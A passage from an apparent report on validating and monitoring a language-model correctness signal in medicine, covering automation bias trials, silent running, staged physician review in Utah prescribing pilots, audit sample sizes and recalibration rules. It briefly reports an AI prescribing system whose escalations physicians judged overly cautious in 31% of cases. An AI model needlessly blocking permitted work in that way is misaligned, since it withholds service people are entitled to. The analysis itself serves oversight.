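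A clinician who reads a wrong answer that the signal has let through is in much the same position, except that the missing flag may look like approval. In the earlier example of a signal that caught 24 of 100 errors, the signal did net harm if clinicians spotted fewer than about 34% of the errors it missed. An experiment reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that rates this low are possible. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 20% of images correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%, compared with about 80% for all three groups when it was right. The setting was artificial, but a staged release, like the experiment, begins with a run of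 good results.

Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians and six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the model's advice. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. The advice was also wrong in half of the cases, and a warning that is right this often is easier to take seriously than one that is right once in 35 times.

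Evidence on frequent alarms comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and returns green, yellow or red. With a correctness signal, people check the model instead, but staff face the same kind of flag. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study. The tool's usefulness depended heavily on its alert thresholds. In early tests, it raised red alerts for more gaps in patients' histories than staff could reasonably fill. The gaps were real, but Penda loosened the rule because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often.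 An earlier version gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

The share of visits that began with a red flag fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. This is good for patients, but it means using a flag can change how common errors are, and therefore how often the flag is right.

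Better decisions may still be hard to detect in patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of the same tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Clinicians' decisions improved, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that ReachMD describes as not statistically significant. According to epocrates, detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital therefore has to count wrong answers to find out whether a signal works, because it can't wait for health outcomes to show this.

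### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live cases but nobody who treats patients sees its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing in the intended setting without affecting care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) give "shadow trial" as another name in *Artificial intelligence in context*.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives an example from a London children's hospital. For six months in 2024, a model predicted how long each newly admitted heart patient would stay. The hospital kept the predictions for 1,052 admissions hidden from clinicians, then compared them with the actual stays.

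That comparison needed no extra work because every patient was eventually discharged. With a correctness signal, someone has to grade the answers. A hospital with 500 answers a day, 10% of them wrong, needs 1,380 answers to measure a detection rate to within five percentage points, and would collect them in about three days. It would do better to run the signal for two months and grade a random 1,380 answers from the whole period. The grading would take just as long, and the sample would include weekends, night shifts and new staff.

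Silent running also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes. For a correctness signal, this includes how many answers come back without a score. However, *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent running can't show whether the system saves staff time, because nobody acts on the output.

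A silent run raises an ethical problem if clinicians already use the model's answers, because the signal will sometimes flag a dangerous answer and clinicians who can't see the flag may act on the answer. The hospital can avoid this by withholding the answers too, or by having a second clinician check every answer until the run ends.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that silent trials are not yet standardised and that there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes CANAIRI, a project that is developing guidance.

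### From full review to an audit

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends running a locked model silently before it influences care and then studying how clinicians use it. A correctness signal could go through the following stages.

| Stage | What clinicians do | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Work as before, without seeing flags | How many errors the signal catches on live questions, and how many answers it would flag |
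| Flags with full review | Read every answer, flagged or not | Whether they read unflagged answers less carefully |
| Partial review | Check all flagged answers and a large random share of the rest | Whether released answers meet the target, and whether staff can handle the work |
| Audit by sample | Check all flagged answers and a small random sample of the rest | Whether anything has changed |

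The second stage is the first chance to measure overreliance, but it is easy to skip because it saves no work. The cleanest method is to hide the flags on a random half of the answers, then compare how many of the signal's missed errors clinicians spot in each half. In the example with an AUROC of 0.75 and 10% of answers wrong, a threshold that catches 90% of errors misses ten per 1,000 answers, so getting 100 missed errors in each half takes 20,000 answers. Practice cases with planted errors, like those in the Pakistani trials, are a substitute that needs fewer answers.

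### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is limited to adults without severe acne and to topical medicines. The AI uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose from a list of preapproved treatments. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, provided the AI meets certain conditions at each stage. Nolla has not reported using an internal correctness signal.

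Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Other accounts differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians approve each of the first 100, and that the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage, while ABC News reports them as "at least weekly".

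If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it is about 0.6%. These limits hold only if the patients are independent draws from the people the system will treat later, and early users of a new app may well be younger or healthier. The AI also has to stay the same throughout the review, and the physicians have to be able to see its mistakes when they review each case. They would miss a skin reaction that appeared later.

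The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers recognise every error. They may see the AI's choice before making up their own minds, as the physicians in the Pakistani trial did. If they spot only half of its errors, 500 reviews that find no errors support an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate, instead of 0.6%.

ABC News reports that the pilot needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. Perfect agreement isn't required and would be unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and at exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. The table compares the agreement rule with that of another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires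 more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

| Cases reviewed | Most disagreements that still pass | Upper 95% limit on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | 5 | 10% |
| Nolla, first 500 patients | 25 | 7% |
| Legion, first 250 requests | 4 | 3.6% |
| Legion, next 1,000 requests | 9 | 1.6% |

An AI whose choices physicians would reject 8% of the time would still pass Nolla's first test about 18% of the time. A disagreement over acne cream is rarely dangerous, so a lenient rule may be reasonable. The rule on serious adverse events matters more, but 500 patients are too few to detect rare harms reliably. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the 500.

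KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. That is a much larger number, but Doctronic's experience shows why the state still wanted a physician to check live cases.

Agreement rates also depend on how reviewers settle disputes. When a Doctronic physician didn't accept a renewal, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first accepted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes grading each disagreement by its risk to the patient, which is a useful addition. In the first two monthly reports, no disagreement was graded above "minor-to-moderate".

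### Errors among the released answers

Once a hospital reviews only flagged answers, it no longer sees the errors that the signal misses. For example, if the signal with an AUROC of 0.75 is used on 10,000 answers in a month, 1,000 of them wrong, it flags 6,550 answers, and reviewers find 900 errors among them. The other 100 errors are missing from the reviewers' records, so the detection rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 90%.

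The records become more misleading if the signal gets worse. Suppose an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. The ranking stays the same, but the old threshold now catches 78% of errors instead of 90%, so the number of wrong answers released more than doubles, from 100 to about 220. To the staff, though, the model seems to have improved, because reviewers receive about 4,670 flagged answers instead of 6,550 and find about 780 errors in them instead of 900.

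Checking only flagged answers hides the errors that the signal misses, a problem medical statisticians call verification bias. A random audit of released answers corrects it. If the hospital checks 345 of the 3,450 answers released in the first month, it should find about ten errors. Because it checked one answer in ten, it estimates that the signal missed 100 errors and caught 900 of 1,000. The interval for the detection rate is about 83% to 95%. A computer has to choose the sample, since staff would tend to pick answers that look interesting. The graders should also get a few flagged answers, so that they can't assume the signal passed every answer they see.

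Small audits often find no errors, even when there are some. If 1% of released answers are wrong, an audit of 100 finds no error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366).

| Released answers audited | Chance of finding no error if 1% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | Upper 95% limit after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 14% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

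The precision of an audit depends on the number of answers checked rather than the percentage. If a service issues 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains only 20. Combining several months gives a tighter limit on the error rate, provided nothing changed in the meantime, but delays the discovery of a sudden fault. A hospital where the system gives few answers should therefore audit most of them, while one with many can audit a small percentage.

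### Changes that unlock a signal

A signal is no longer locked after any change that affects the hidden states or the threshold, including changes that don't appear to involve the signal.

| Change | Evidence on whether the signal survives |
|---|---|
| A different model | *CHORD* found detectors little better than chance on another model of similar size |
| Fine-tuning, or further training of the same model | Alkiek and colleagues raised a probe's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.84 this way, so training can change what the hidden states contain |
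| A new sampling temperature | Liu's probe fell from 0.72 to 0.61 on answers generated mainly at a lower temperature |
| A new prompt or style of question | In Mishra and colleagues' tests, one model's best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles |
| A retrieval system, which adds documents to the prompt | Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, and retrieval replaces recall with reading |
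| Compression, which stores weights at lower precision | It alters every hidden state a little, and the effect on a given probe needs measuring |

None of these experiments followed a working probe through a vendor's update, and there is much less evidence on compression and routine fine-tuning than on switching models. A small update could have little effect on a probe. The hospital or vendor can get a first indication without new grading by running stored, graded answers through the old and new versions of the model. The text is the same, so the old grades still apply, and any difference in the flags comes from the update. But this tests the probe only on the old model's mistakes. The new version will make some new ones, and the hospital or vendor has to grade new answers to find out whether the probe catches them.

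Companies have good reasons to adjust a system after the strictest review has ended. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. If it removed all the overly cautious escalations, about 9% of all requests would move from a physician to the AI, and the original 91% agreement rate would not cover them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that vendors may be able to make large changes to an accepted tool without the original level of scrutiny. As a safeguard, Nolla's contract requires signed written approval from all parties for any change to the agreed safety protocol, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement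 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the maker set them out at the first assessment.

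If a correctness signal is regulated as part of a device, such a plan could plausibly cover resetting the threshold on new local labels, with a fixed sample size and pass mark. Including a new language model would be harder, because nobody can describe its mistakes before it exists.

### When to re-test, recalibrate or switch off

Without grading any answers, the hospital can monitor the share of answers flagged, the spread of scores and the number of answers without a score every day. In the example where every score rose by half a standard deviation, the flagged share fell from about 65% to 47%. At 500 answers a day, that drop would be obvious within a day. But if new kinds of error get high scores while the overall mix of scores stays the same, the hospital will find them only through the audit.

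The hospital needs to set an alarm level for the audit beforehand, or staff will argue over each bad month. Suppose it accepts a 2.9% error rate among released answers and audits 200 of them a month, so it expects about six errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the signal hasn't changed. Raising the level to 13 cuts that chance to about 7%, but the audit would then detect a doubled error rate in only 38% of months, or within three months about 76% of the time. For high-risk answers, such as drug doses, the hospital could reasonably accept more false alarms or pay for larger audits.

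The table lists a suggested response to each kind of problem. These rules are inferences from the evidence on thresholds and audits, because no regulator has published rules for correctness signals.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The flagged share moves outside its usual range | Look for a change in the model, prompt or users, and enlarge the audit until someone finds the cause |
| The audit reaches its alarm level | Go back to full review while the team investigates |
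| Scores have shifted but still rank answers as well as before | Reset the threshold on one set of new labels and measure it on another |
| The signal no longer ranks answers well | Retrain or replace the probe, then start again with silent running |
| The vendor changes the model, its precision, the prompt, the retrieval system or the sampling settings | Run the stored answers first, then test on newly graded ones before relying on the flags |
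| A released answer seriously harms a patient | Stop automatic release for that kind of question at once |

If the software fails to compute a score, or someone disables the probe, the system should send answers to a person by default rather than release them unflagged. The hospital needs to know in advance whether it has enough people for this. In the example, full review means checking 1,000 answers instead of 655. If staff can't manage that, the hospital has to stop offering the service until the signal passes its test again.
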